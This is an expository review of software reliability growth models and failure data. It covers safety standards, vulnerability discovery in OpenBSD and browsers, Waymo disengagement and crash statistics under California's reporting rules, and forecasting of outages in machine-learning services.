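IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does allow a statistical argument. An advisory annex to its 2010 edition sets out how much failure-free operation existing software needs to qualify for each of four safety integrity levels. For the highest level, software in a system that runs continuously needs 4.6 billion hours at 99% confidence, the same figure as in the calculation above. For a system that acts only on demand, the requirements range from 460 failure-free demands at the lowest level to 460,000 at the highest. The annex does not count a trend of improvement towards these requirements.

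Daniels and Tudor think even this is too generous. They argue that a program's chance of success is rarely the same each time it runs, because it depends on stored data and changing surroundings. Their examples show that a long record without failures can mislead, which strengthens the case against claims of very high reliability. The examples are less persuasive against modest claims, because testers can deliberately vary the conditions and still run the program for long enough.

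The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), from a review of US defence systems, finds that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the future reliability of software in development. The main reason it gives is that corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability does not improve steadily. The Council prefers measures taken from the code and its history, such as how much of the code has recently changed. These measures indicate where faults are likely but do not by themselves give a failure rate.

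In a companion chapter, *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), which deals mainly with hardware and complete systems, the National Research Council assesses three uses of the models. It considers them reasonable for planning how much testing to do if the assumed growth rate comes from similar systems. It accepts them for tracking progress but doubts that they do this better than ordinary regression. It does not support using them to forecast when a system will reach its reliability target unless they have been comprehensively validated, and it expects that such validation would usually show the forecasts failing beyond the very near future.

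### Modest targets and safety arguments

The planning curve that the National Research Council reproduces illustrates the level of reliability at which growth models are useful. The system must average 65 hours between failures in operation. The planners aim for 81 hours in the operational test, to leave a margin, and for 90 hours at the end of development, because the operational test may reveal new kinds of failure. A team could run such a system for several thousand hours near its target, record dozens of failures and check its forecasts against them.

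Karanta, who reviewed the models for Finland's nuclear safety programme, complains that the models need too much data even for modest reliability claims, but still thinks they can add to other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini are more positive about modest targets. They hold that accurate predictions are possible in many cases, and that analysts can tell when to trust them.

Safety engineers can sometimes lower the reliability target. The emergency shutdown software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor originally had to have a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, and a new analysis of the whole reactor found that one in 1,000 would be enough. At 99% confidence, the change reduces the number of failure-free test demands needed from about 46,000 to 4,600. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume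 a figure better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant with a stricter overall target needs other protection as well.

It is hard to show how much reliability a second, separately written program adds. In experiments, separate versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. Two programs that each fail on one demand in 1,000 may therefore fail together more often than the one in a million that independence would imply. Anyone relying on two versions has to estimate how often both will fail on the same demand, and measuring this directly takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the pair.

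A good development process is also weaker evidence of reliability than it may appear. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten earlier products and all ten met their targets. Assuming no prior knowledge of how well the method works, Littlewood and Strigini estimate that after n successes in n attempts, the next product has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, which is 11/12 here. A one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is far too high if a miss could kill people, and even this estimate depends on the new product being similar to the old ones.

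Anyone making a safety argument from failure data would therefore have to start from the whole system and show how reliable the software needs to be, given whatever else would prevent an accident. They would also have to show that the hours of operation came from the version now going into service, under conditions like those it will meet, and that someone would have noticed any failures. If the program changed during those hours, they would need to justify counting the hours before the change. They could use a growth forecast only for failure rates near those at which the model's predictions had already proved accurate for that program.

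## What can be predicted when failures are reported but use is not measured?

Most data on software in use do not include hours of operation. A vendor may have dated bug reports but no record of how long customers ran the program or how many failures they did not report.

A failure becomes a report only if someone notices it and takes the trouble to report it. The number of reports in a period is therefore the product of three quantities:

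reports = failure rate per unit of use × amount of use × share of failures reported.

Suppose that from one year to the next a program's use triples, the share of failures that users report doubles, and the number of reports quadruples. If the failure rate had not changed, the number of reports would have risen sixfold. It rose only fourfold, so the failure rate fell by a third, to 4/6 of what it was. A growth model fitted to the report dates would show the program getting worse. It would still do so after correcting for use alone, because reports per unit of use rose by a third.

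### How reporting distorts the times between failures

Duplicate reports are the simplest problem. If ten customers report the same crash in one afternoon, the record gains nine very short intervals that are little help in predicting how soon a different fault will cause a failure.

Reporting delays can make a program seem to grow more reliable when it isn't. Suppose a program fails ten times a month and the delays before failures are reported are exponentially distributed, with an average of six months. An analyst who sorts today's reports by the month of the failure will find about 8.5 failures for the month a year ago, 6 for the month half a year ago and fewer than 1 for the latest month. Sorting by report date instead makes the program seem to deteriorate, because few reports arrive in the first months.

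Bursts of attention also produce clusters of discoveries. When security researchers learn of a new type of flaw, they search for it everywhere, and discoveries rise for a while even though the software has not changed. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, gives the example of integer overflows, a type of programming mistake.

The number of reported failures also depends on what is counted as one failure. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) describes a memory flaw in Firefox that has one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US National Vulnerability Database. Switching from advisories to bug entries could therefore triple the count without any new flaw being found.

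Recalibration can correct for a distortion that affects every prediction in the same way. If duplicate reports always make a fifth of the intervals very short, the past u values will reflect this, and the corrected distribution will give short intervals more probability. If users always report one failure in ten, a forecast of the next report may need no correction. But the u-plot compares predicted reports with actual reports, so it can look perfect even when failures are ten times as frequent as the predicted reports.

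A changing distortion is harder to correct because recalibration can't work until there are enough new outcomes to show the change, as after a new release. If a new definition triples the rate of reports and the model does not adapt, about 88% of outcomes will fall below the medians of exponential predictions that were accurate until then. Steady growth in use causes less trouble because the errors may stay about the same size until the growth stops.

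### Vulnerabilities in OpenBSD

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone violate a system's security policy. Researchers who apply growth models to vulnerabilities treat each discovery as a failure. The relevant exposure is then the effort people put into searching for vulnerabilities, because attackers and security researchers deliberately try inputs that ordinary users rarely enter.

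Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. He found no convincing decline in the rate for three of the four operating systems he studied. Ozment questioned the data because the database Rescorla used did not reliably list the older versions a vulnerability affected, so vulnerabilities could seem newer than they were.

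Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, compiled a more careful record of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers emphasise security. He combined the project's own list with four public databases, then searched old source code to find when each vulnerability entered the program and when the developers first tried to repair it. He kept only the vulnerabilities already present in version 2.2, so that new code would not add to the count.

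Ozment also had to decide what counted as one discovery. People often find several related flaws together, and outside suppliers sometimes release one patch for many undisclosed flaws. He analysed the data both ways, counting such flaws separately and counting each group once. In *Milk or Wine*, a longer study published in 2006, Ozment and Schechter grouped them and started from version 2.3, the first stable release with consistent documentation of vulnerabilities.

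| | Version 2.2, flaws counted separately | Version 2.2, related flaws grouped | Version 2.3, related flaws grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 54 months | 54 months | 7.5 years |
| Discoveries | 79 | 68 | 87 |
| Median interval | 7 days | 13.5 days | 18 days |
| Models that passed the tests | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The tests covered bias, trend, noise and goodness of fit, and included the u-plot and y-plot. Three models passed on the grouped data for version 2.2: the logarithmic model, the Littlewood–Verrall model, and Moranda's geometric model, in which each repair lowers the failure rate by a fixed percentage. The logarithmic model's likelihood was higher than those of the other two by about 7 to 1 and 9 to 1, but a larger lead on System 1 had vanished within 20 failures. The tests were also not demanding, because with at most 67 intervals to predict, the u-plot could easily have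 missed a 50% overstatement of the mean.

Ozment then applied a Laplace test, which checks whether events cluster towards the beginning or end of a period. For the grouped data, the test could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Interest in computer security grew greatly between 1997 and 2002, so more people were probably searching by the end. He thought this probably made OpenBSD look less secure than it was, but he had no measure of effort, so he called the results inconclusive.

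The evidence of a decline was clearer in the 2006 study. Of the 140 vulnerabilities it recorded, 87 were already in version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter dated each discovery by the public report or the first attempted repair, whichever came earlier, because the true date was often unknown. They counted 58 discoveries in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, and the decrease was significant on the Laplace test by the end of the sixth year.

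Only the logarithmic model passed this time. It estimated that discovery had slowed from one vulnerability every 20 days to one every 42. Ozment and Schechter also report its estimate that 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities had been found, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the model has no final total.

They did not claim to know how much harder it had become to find a vulnerability, because the reports did not show how many people had searched, for how long or with what skill. They also did not consider severity, although OpenBSD had added protections that made some vulnerabilities less harmful. The decline is good evidence that fewer easily found vulnerabilities remained if effort held steady or grew, but much weaker evidence if researchers lost interest in the old code.

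Other projects give some reason to worry that the number of fixes partly reflects effort. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, which runs Java web applications. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More fixes may have required more people, or more people may have produced more fixes. In either case, the number of fixes would be a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities remain.

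*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extends the OpenBSD record to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities and found that the number per line of code almost always fell from one release to the next. However, half of the vulnerabilities survived for more than 477 days after release, and a tenth for more than seven years. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the newest releases may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities. The count also depends heavily on the source, since 136 of the 263 had no identifier in the standard public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

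### Comparing models of vulnerability discovery

By 2007 researchers had proposed several models for vulnerabilities. Ozment objected that most of this work ignored the models' assumptions. Few studies tested whether discoveries were independent, and many treated a program as unchanged while its developers were adding code. In his own later tests, he found that discoveries of some types of vulnerability depended on one another even in his OpenBSD data. In 2005 he had suggested that customers could use such models to compare products, but he now called that proposal premature.

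Nguyen and Massacci tested eight models on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They treated each release separately because successive Firefox versions could differ in 30% or more of their code. They also repeated the analysis with different definitions of a vulnerability. Starting six months after release, they fitted each model to the monthly totals so far, then measured how well it forecast the next 3, 6 or 12 months.

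They rejected two models outright, Anderson's thermodynamic model and Rescorla's quadratic model. For the first 12 months after release, the best model was a straight line, which assumes a constant rate of discovery. For months 13 to 36, the best was Alhazmi and Malaiya's logistic model, an S-shaped curve. The journal version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), reaches much the same conclusion but finds the straight line best for the first 6 to 12 months.

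A straight line can forecast vulnerability reports well without showing any growth in security. A logistic curve fitted to reports from the first 30 months of Firefox 3.0 levels off at 183 vulnerabilities. Discoveries might slow down because few vulnerabilities remain, or because users and researchers have moved to a newer version.

Nguyen and Massacci's measure of fit is also questionable, because they applied a chi-square test to cumulative totals. The test assumes separate counts, but each month's total includes all the earlier ones. Their forecasting results are more useful, although they concern numbers of vulnerabilities and not full predictive distributions.

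Errors in the databases add uncertainty. In *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) noticed that almost all of Chrome's vulnerabilities appeared to date from its first versions. They checked whether the versions listed as vulnerable really were, and found several errors. Such errors can make old code look responsible for flaws that developers introduced later.

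### Forecasting ordinary defects in the field

Vulnerabilities are unusual because people search for them deliberately, but ordinary defects have also been hard to forecast. Li, Shaw and Herbsleb (2004) fitted several common models to the defects found after each of 22 releases of widely used systems, including OpenBSD and Tomcat. The Weibull model fitted best for 16 of the releases.

A vendor planning support needs a forecast before those defects arrive, so Li and colleagues also examined whether they could estimate a new release's Weibull parameters from those of earlier releases. They tried moving averages of the parameters from recent releases, and exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to the latest. This is a harder test than fitting a curve after the defects are reported, because the patterns of use and reporting must carry over from earlier releases as well as the pattern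 of faults.

*An Empirical Comparison of Field Defect Modeling Methods* reports forecasts of defect rates for a large commercial system, made by combining a curve over time with measurements of the software. The forecasts failed on the Theil statistic, which in one common form compares a forecast's errors with the errors from assuming no change. Simple ratios predicted the total number of defects in the first six months after deployment more accurately than more complex methods did. A basic ratio method might multiply the size of the new release by the number of defects per line in the last one. This can work if use and reporting stay similar, but it doesn't show when they change.

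### What would make the reports more informative?

The most direct solution is to measure use. Christenson's forecasts for telephone switches, based on customers' problem reports, worked because he knew how many switching modules were running each day. Miles driven can be a similar measure for vehicles. For other software, a vendor might count active users, requests or hours of running time. Even a relative measure helps, since knowing that use doubled is enough to adjust a trend.

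Installation counts are often easier to obtain than measurements of use. In *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011), Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues studied packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and argued that widely deployed programs have more reported defects regardless of their quality. Dividing the number of defect reports by the number of installations would correct part of that bias, but an installed program may go unused, and its users may rarely report anything.

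The number of users is a doubtful substitute for the effort spent looking for vulnerabilities. Ozment found no evidence that a fixed proportion of users look for them, and researchers may choose a program because it is in the news. He had earlier suggested counting the people who post to security mailing lists, which might at least show whether the number of searchers had doubled. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, preferred to ask how extensively a program had been audited, who had audited it and how complex the latest vulnerabilities were. The answers may help to compare two products, but they do not provide a unit of exposure for a growth model.

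None of these measures shows what share of failures users report. A vendor could estimate it by checking a random sample of use. If a service had 2 million sessions in a month and users reported 400 distinct failures, staff might examine 5,000 random sessions and find 20 failures. That would suggest about 8,000 failures in all, of which users reported 5%. The estimate is rough, with 95% limits of about 3% and 8%, and it depends on staff recognising failures that users missed. Staff would have to repeat the check to see whether the share was changing.

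Without such a check, a forecast of reports can still help the people who handle them. A support team expecting 60 reports next month instead of 40 needs more staff, whether the software has become worse or has more users. Vendors can use the forecast to plan patches, and system administrators can use it to estimate how often they will need to install them. The forecast should include a range, and the team should check it against later reports, using a moving window if reporting habits are changing.

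Nguyen and Massacci also propose using forecasts to decide whether to keep a browser release or upgrade. Report volume is a less reliable guide to that decision. If the forecast is five new vulnerabilities for the old release and twenty for the new one, the old release may be safer, or researchers may have stopped examining it while attackers continue to.

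## How well did the models predict autonomous-vehicle disengagements?

California required each company testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report both its disengagements and the miles it drove. The mileage shows how much the software was used, which most failure reports don't record. The companies kept updating their software as they tested it, and much of it used machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to recognise objects or respond to traffic. The reports therefore allow the most direct test so far of growth models on systems that use machine learning.

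A disengagement occurs when a vehicle under test leaves autonomous mode or its driver takes over. The official definition, given in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), covers detected failures of the technology and cases where safety requires the driver to take immediate control. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, examined 5,328 disengagements from 2014 to 2016 and attributed 64% of them to the machine-learning systems. Retraining such a system can correct one mistake but change its behaviour elsewhere, which makes the classic assumption of perfect repair especially doubtful.

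Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, drove by far the most miles in the early years. The first two rows below come from Banerjee and colleagues, and the last two from a statement Waymo published in 2019. The counts marked "about" are calculated from Waymo's miles and rates.

| Reporting period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2015 | 424,332 | 341 | 1,244 |
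| Year to November 2016 | 635,868 | 123 | 5,170 |
| Year to November 2017 | 352,000 | about 63 | 5,595 |
| Year to November 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |

The distance between disengagements quadrupled, barely changed for a year and then doubled. A forecaster with only the first two rows would have had little reason to expect the pause.

### Forecasts from monthly totals

In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) used records covering over 1.4 million miles driven by Waymo and about 141,000 by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary. The companies reported miles by the month, so outsiders didn't know how far each fleet had driven at each disengagement. Merkel therefore fitted curves to the cumulative monthly totals by least squares. He chose Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model and the S-shaped Gompertz curve because both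 had done well in Ullah and colleagues' comparison.

On the complete records, the logarithmic curve had a standard error of 2.5 cumulative disengagements for each company. The Gompertz curve had a standard error of 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Neither company's record showed the slow start that an S-shaped curve assumes.

Merkel then fitted the models to the first two thirds of the months and compared the resulting curves with the rest, roughly a year for Waymo. The fitting routine found no plausible Gompertz curve for either company. The logarithmic curve predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, with standard errors of 2.9 and 2.8. Merkel does not specify whether these errors cover the forecast months, the fitted months or both. If they cover only the fitted months, they do not measure the accuracy of the forecasts. He judged the later data "broadly consistent"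 with the predictions, though the confidence intervals were fairly wide.

Growth models can usefully be compared with a forecast of no further improvement. At the rate for the year to November 2016, Waymo would have had 68 disengagements in the 352,000 miles it drove the following year. It had about 63, so a growth model could hardly have done better. The same method failed a year later, predicting about 214 disengagements when only about 110 occurred. Merkel's test ended before that second improvement, so it could not show whether the logarithmic model would have predicted it.

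Road miles were also an incomplete measure of the testing that led to repairs. Waymo ran simulations, used a private test track and was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which did not require companies to disclose disengagements. The vehicles in California presumably benefited from repairs prompted by this other testing. The roads and weather may also have become harder, which would have hidden some of the improvement.

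### Predictions of Waymo's next disengagement

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the full set of checks that Littlewood's group had developed. They needed the miles between successive disengagements, which the reports did not give, so they placed each month's disengagements at random over the miles driven that month, as Lyu suggests for failure counts. They repeated this to see how much the results depended on the placement.

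However, every repetition simulated distances as if the failure rate were constant within each month, even if half of that month's real disengagements happened at one set of roadworks on one morning. The repetitions could therefore test how well the predictions followed the trend from month to month, but not how accurate they were when disengagements clustered within a month.

Zhao and colleagues ran eight growth models on 528 disengagements and showed the results for five: Goel–Okumoto, Duane's power law, Musa–Okumoto, Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall. After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next. Goel–Okumoto gave the longest distances, while Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall gave shorter ones. The u-plots confirmed that most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated. Littlewood's model tended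 to be too pessimistic here, although Abdel-Ghaly had placed it in the optimistic group.

This record is long by the field's standards. With about 500 predictions, a u-plot distance of roughly 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would usually detect even a constant 25% error in the predicted mean.

Recalibration, which uses the errors in earlier predictions to correct new ones, brought the models' medians closer together and greatly reduced the bias of most of them. It made Musa–Okumoto slightly more pessimistic, as can happen when there was little bias to remove. Prequential likelihoods showed that, from about the 400th disengagement, even the recalibrated Goel–Okumoto predictions were less accurate than those of the other four models, which by then roughly agreed with one another. According to the annual counts, the 400th disengagement fell in the year before Waymo's improvement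 paused. The pause may explain why Goel–Okumoto, which assumes a finite total of failures, did worst.

Zhao and colleagues used the four models that agreed to estimate a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. It is unclear whether their data ended in November 2017 or November 2018. They give the length of the record as 51 months, which would run to November 2018. But the count of 528 disengagements fits the earlier date, since the annual figures add up to about 527 by November 2017 and about 637 by November 2018. If the data ended in 2017, the estimate was a good forecast, because the next year's average of 11,017 miles corresponds to a median of about 7,600 for an exponential distribution. If the data included 2018, the estimate only agrees with figures already used to make it.

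Zhao and colleagues recommend using growth models to help plan tests. They tested only predictions of the next disengagement, so their results do not show how well the models would forecast a year ahead.

### A later record that the standard model did not fit

In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) separated later Waymo disengagements by cause. They studied vehicles that had test drivers and entered service between April 2019 and November 2022.

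Jäger and colleagues also examined disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies, using vehicles that had started between December 2020 and November 2021. The rate rose at first and fell markedly after about six months. A power law fitted badly, whether they measured use in days or in miles, because it can describe only a rate that keeps rising or keeps falling. They concluded that they could not forecast from it, so they made no forecast. They did not know which software version each vehicle had run and assumed that all the vehicles received the same updates. A single faulty release, later corrected, could have produced a similar rise and fall.

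Disengagements caused by perception failures, in which the sensors or their software did not detect objects accurately, showed no such improvement. After the first 100 days, they occurred at an almost constant rate of about one per vehicle every four years. The rate per mile rose, especially above 18,000 miles. A model fitted to all disengagements together could therefore show reliability growth even though one important kind of failure was not becoming rarer.

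### Do fewer disengagements mean fewer crashes?

Merkel thought it at least plausible that disengagements fall at roughly the same rate as the accidents the vehicle would have caused without a driver to intervene. He therefore suggested that growth models could help regulators estimate safety without an impractical amount of testing. The assumed link between disengagements and accidents needs its own evidence, because a disengagement depends on the test driver as well as the vehicle.

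Drivers often take over as a precaution, and companies differ in when they want drivers to do so. In the reports that Banerjee and colleagues studied, Mercedes-Benz recorded 1,024 disengagements in 1,739 miles, or one every 1.7 miles, while Waymo averaged one every 1,244 miles over the same period. Differences in technology, roads, instructions to drivers and reporting may each account for part of this gap. Bosch and Cruise classed all their disengagements as planned tests. Each company also used its own report format, and only some gave times, road types and weather.

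A disengagement count can combine events of very different seriousness. In October 2021, a test vehicle run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly, a harmless rounding discrepancy had shut down the vehicle's driving system less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. That shutdown counts as one disengagement, and so does a driver taking over early because a cyclist looks unsteady.

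Zhao and colleagues call it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to read the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, partly because doing so rewards companies for reducing disengagements instead of risk. They also warn that better software may leave drivers less ready to intervene. Suppose a vehicle makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and the test driver catches 99. A better version makes only 50, but the driver has come to trust it and catches 48. Disengagements fall by about half, but crashes double from one to two.

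In Waymo's early figures, disengagements became much rarer but accidents did not. Waymo reported 9 accidents in the first period of the table above, or about one per 47,000 miles, and 16 in the second, or about one per 40,000 miles. If the accident rate had fallen as fast as the disengagement rate, there would have been about three accidents in the second period. Favarò and colleagues, whose work Merkel discusses, likewise found that Waymo's accidents up to 2017 rose in proportion to the distance driven.

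Merkel replies that other drivers caused many of these accidents, so even a perfect vehicle would have had some of them. That is a fair objection to using raw accident counts, but a vehicle's unusual movement can contribute to an accident even when another driver is legally at fault, as in a case that Banerjee and colleagues describe. A Waymo vehicle stopped before a turn and then edged forward to see the traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn and hit it.

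Driving on new roads can raise the disengagement rate. In its 2019 statement, Waymo argued that disengagements in new territory are "actually a good thing", because they reveal problems that engineers can solve. It also asked for a wider range of evidence than disengagements. Yet in the same statement, Waymo presented the 50% fall in its disengagement rate as a sign that its cars were improving. Either interpretation can be right, but an outsider needs to know where the cars drove to tell which one applies.

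### Claims about deaths from prior evidence and test miles

For accidents, Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference instead of extrapolating a growth curve. An assessor can seldom justify the complete prior distribution that an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs, so this method requires only a limited statement of prior belief and applies the least favourable prior consistent with it.

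In the main example, a company aims to make its vehicles 100 times safer than human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. An assessor is already 90% confident that it has met this target and wants 95% confidence that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the company's target rate and p the human rate.

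If there are no deaths in the test, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The chances of driving n miles without a death are then e^(−εn) and e^(−pn). By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers become

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1.

| Prior confidence in the target | Starting odds | Increase needed | Miles without a death |
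|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 times | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 times | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 times | 69 million |

Zhao and colleagues report the first and last rows, and the middle one follows from the formula. Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation used no prior evidence and arrived at 275 million miles for the same claim. The conservative method requires a quarter of that distance if the assessor is confident at the start, and nearly twice that distance if the assessor is doubtful.

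Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the prior. An assessor who began with 95% confidence would need no test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety system that is separate from the machine learning and brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to justify a prior strong enough for the levels of safety now wanted. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the company's own target, however long the test.

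Deaths during the test make the requirement much harder to meet. To claim a rate 20% better than that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the RAND approach needs about 5 billion miles and the conservative method about 79 billion. The conservative method needs more because its least favourable prior puts 90% probability on an almost perfect vehicle, which the deaths make very unlikely. For less demanding uses, the distances are practical. For a robot that inspects offshore rigs, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles could support a claim of under one failure in 1,000 miles, given the same 90% prior confidence that the robot meets a target ten times stricter.

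All these figures assume a constant chance of failure per mile. Zhao and colleagues defend this assumption as a first approximation if a stable safety system determines how often accidents happen, but they note that changes to the driving software also change the situations the safety system has to handle.

### Driverless vehicles compared with human drivers

In the second part of their study, Jäger and colleagues also assumed a constant rate and did not use the disengagement trends from the first part. They compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless vehicles in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers there. The human figures came from a University of Michigan study that covered 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018 and excluded faster roads. Those drivers had one crash every 15,414 miles and one crash with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. Jäger and colleagues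 doubled both distances, reasoning that one party is usually to blame for a two-vehicle crash.

Waymo's driverless vehicles had 21 recorded crashes in 1,240,569 miles. From the reports, the researchers judged the Waymo vehicle to be at fault in five. They could not tell from the descriptions how serious some of these were, so they tried several classifications. Counting two crashes as carrying a meaningful risk of injury gave them 97.6% confidence that Waymo's rate was no worse than the human rate, and counting one gave 99.4%. For crashes of any severity, their confidence was above 99.9999%.

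The result for injury risk depends heavily on a few judgements. On the same calculation, a third crash in that category would lower the confidence to about 93%. The researchers decided fault from brief reports, some of which omitted the speed or the vehicle's identity, and they assumed that human drivers were at fault in half of their crashes. The human data was also at least four years older. Still, this comparison is more informative about safety than any disengagement trend, because it counts crashes, uses miles driven with nobody at the wheel and takes its benchmark from the same city. It does not cover deaths, since the human data did not include them and 1.2 million miles would be far too few to estimate a death rate.

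### California replaces the measure

California has now ended the disengagement reports. An announcement of 28 April, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists the new measures as system failures, vehicle immobilisations and hard braking, along with miles travelled and fuller crash reports. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

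The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The definition the Assembly quoted was narrower, covering only failures and interventions needed for safety. Companies may well have differed too in what they reported, given how much these official descriptions differ.

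Under the new rules, a company testing with a driver must report each time the driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. The malfunction requirement should exclude many precautionary takeovers, but someone still has to decide whether a malfunction prompted the driver to act.

The two series can't simply be joined. If half of the old disengagements were precautionary, the count would halve at the changeover with no change in the vehicles, and the drop would look like improvement in a growth model. There may also be a nine-month gap in the data. The last annual reporting period ended in November 2025, and the California DMV set the new reports to begin 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were announced, the new reports began in late August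 2026, and the months between would be missing unless companies report them separately.

The new data will be better in some ways. Reports are monthly instead of annual, and each system failure comes with its date, time, location and cause. But miles are still monthly totals. Merkel had asked for the fleet's cumulative distance at each event, which would have made it unnecessary to place events at random, but the new rules do not require it. The required details for a system failure also do not include the software version, so outsiders still cannot match failures to updates.

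The rules also cover vehicles in commercial service, which the disengagement reports never did. By the California State Assembly's figures, companies drove about 9 million test miles in the last reporting year, while Waymo drove 61.5 million miles of all kinds between 2023 and September 2025. Companies will have to report when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. Such events can be strongly correlated. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Not all of those stops would meet the new definition, but a model that treated them as independent failures would give a badly wrong estimate of the time until the next one.

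Companies must now report crashes in the same format for test and commercial vehicles. Nationally, they have reported 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths. To turn these counts into rates, analysts need to know how many miles the same vehicles drove on the same kinds of road. California's monthly mileage reports could supply some of this mileage data.

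## Can reports of AI failures support credible predictions?

California's vehicle companies had to report how far their vehicles drove, but reports of other AI failures rarely include any measure of use. What else they contain depends on who keeps the record. The operator of a service may count outages, when the service stops working properly for its users, and may also log a particular model's wrong answers or harmful actions. People outside the company mostly rely on public collections, which editors or computers compile from news stories and other published documents.

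### Outages of machine-learning services

Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, compared four ways of forecasting outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. The data covered seven years, and Yim counted only problems that staff had graded as medium or worse. At the start of each month, each method forecast that month's number of outages:

- The simplest method repeated the previous month's count.
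- A moving average took the mean of the last several months.
- An autoregressive model estimated how each month's count depended on the months before it.
- TimesFM, a neural network already trained on many other time series, continued the sequence of past counts.

The table gives each method's average error, using the length of history that suited it best. The errors are calculated from Yim's normalised figures and shown as percentages of the average monthly count over the seven years.

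| Method | Years 2–7 | Years 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous month | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Autoregressive model | 22.0% | 14.8% |
| Moving average | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| TimesFM | 17.6% | 12.8% |

TimesFM's overall lead across the six years was tiny, and it would have disappeared if the network had used six or eight months of history instead of seven. TimesFM did better on squared errors, which give more weight to large misses. Yim found that TimesFM worked well during the large swings of the early years, while the moving average suited the steadier later years.

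Yim also forecast the seventh year's total for outages caused by experiments. Twelve months before the end of the year, the moving average's forecast was 2% too high, the autoregressive model's was 6% too low and TimesFM's was 9% too low. These errors were small partly because monthly errors cancelled out. One month before the end, all three methods overestimated the final month by about 60% to 110%.

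Yim did not test any growth model's predictions. Yim argues that such models assume a fixed stock of faults, whereas frequent updates keep adding new ones. After fitting standard distributions to the outage counts, Yim also concludes that one-parameter models are too simple. That does not rule out the Jelinski–Moranda model or either of Musa's, which all have two parameters. Outages fell markedly after about 40 months, and a growth model might have been useful then. The following years were steadier, with less of a trend to predict.

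These services run continuously, so calendar time is a reasonable measure of exposure. The number of changes might be a better one, because experiments caused 18.6% of outages in the last three years and migrations caused 9%. However, giving TimesFM data on which months had a freeze on code changes did not improve its forecasts.

An outage forecast is weak evidence of whether a model's answers are right, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice without having an outage. Staff attributed only 2.9% of the outages in those three years to machine learning, though more than half had none of the eight causes that Yim used.

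### Failures of one model

An operator can count wrong answers and knows how many requests the model handled, but such logs are rarely public. In the closest example, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses figures published by OpenAI to estimate how often chatbots in the United States responded badly to people considering suicide or self-harm.

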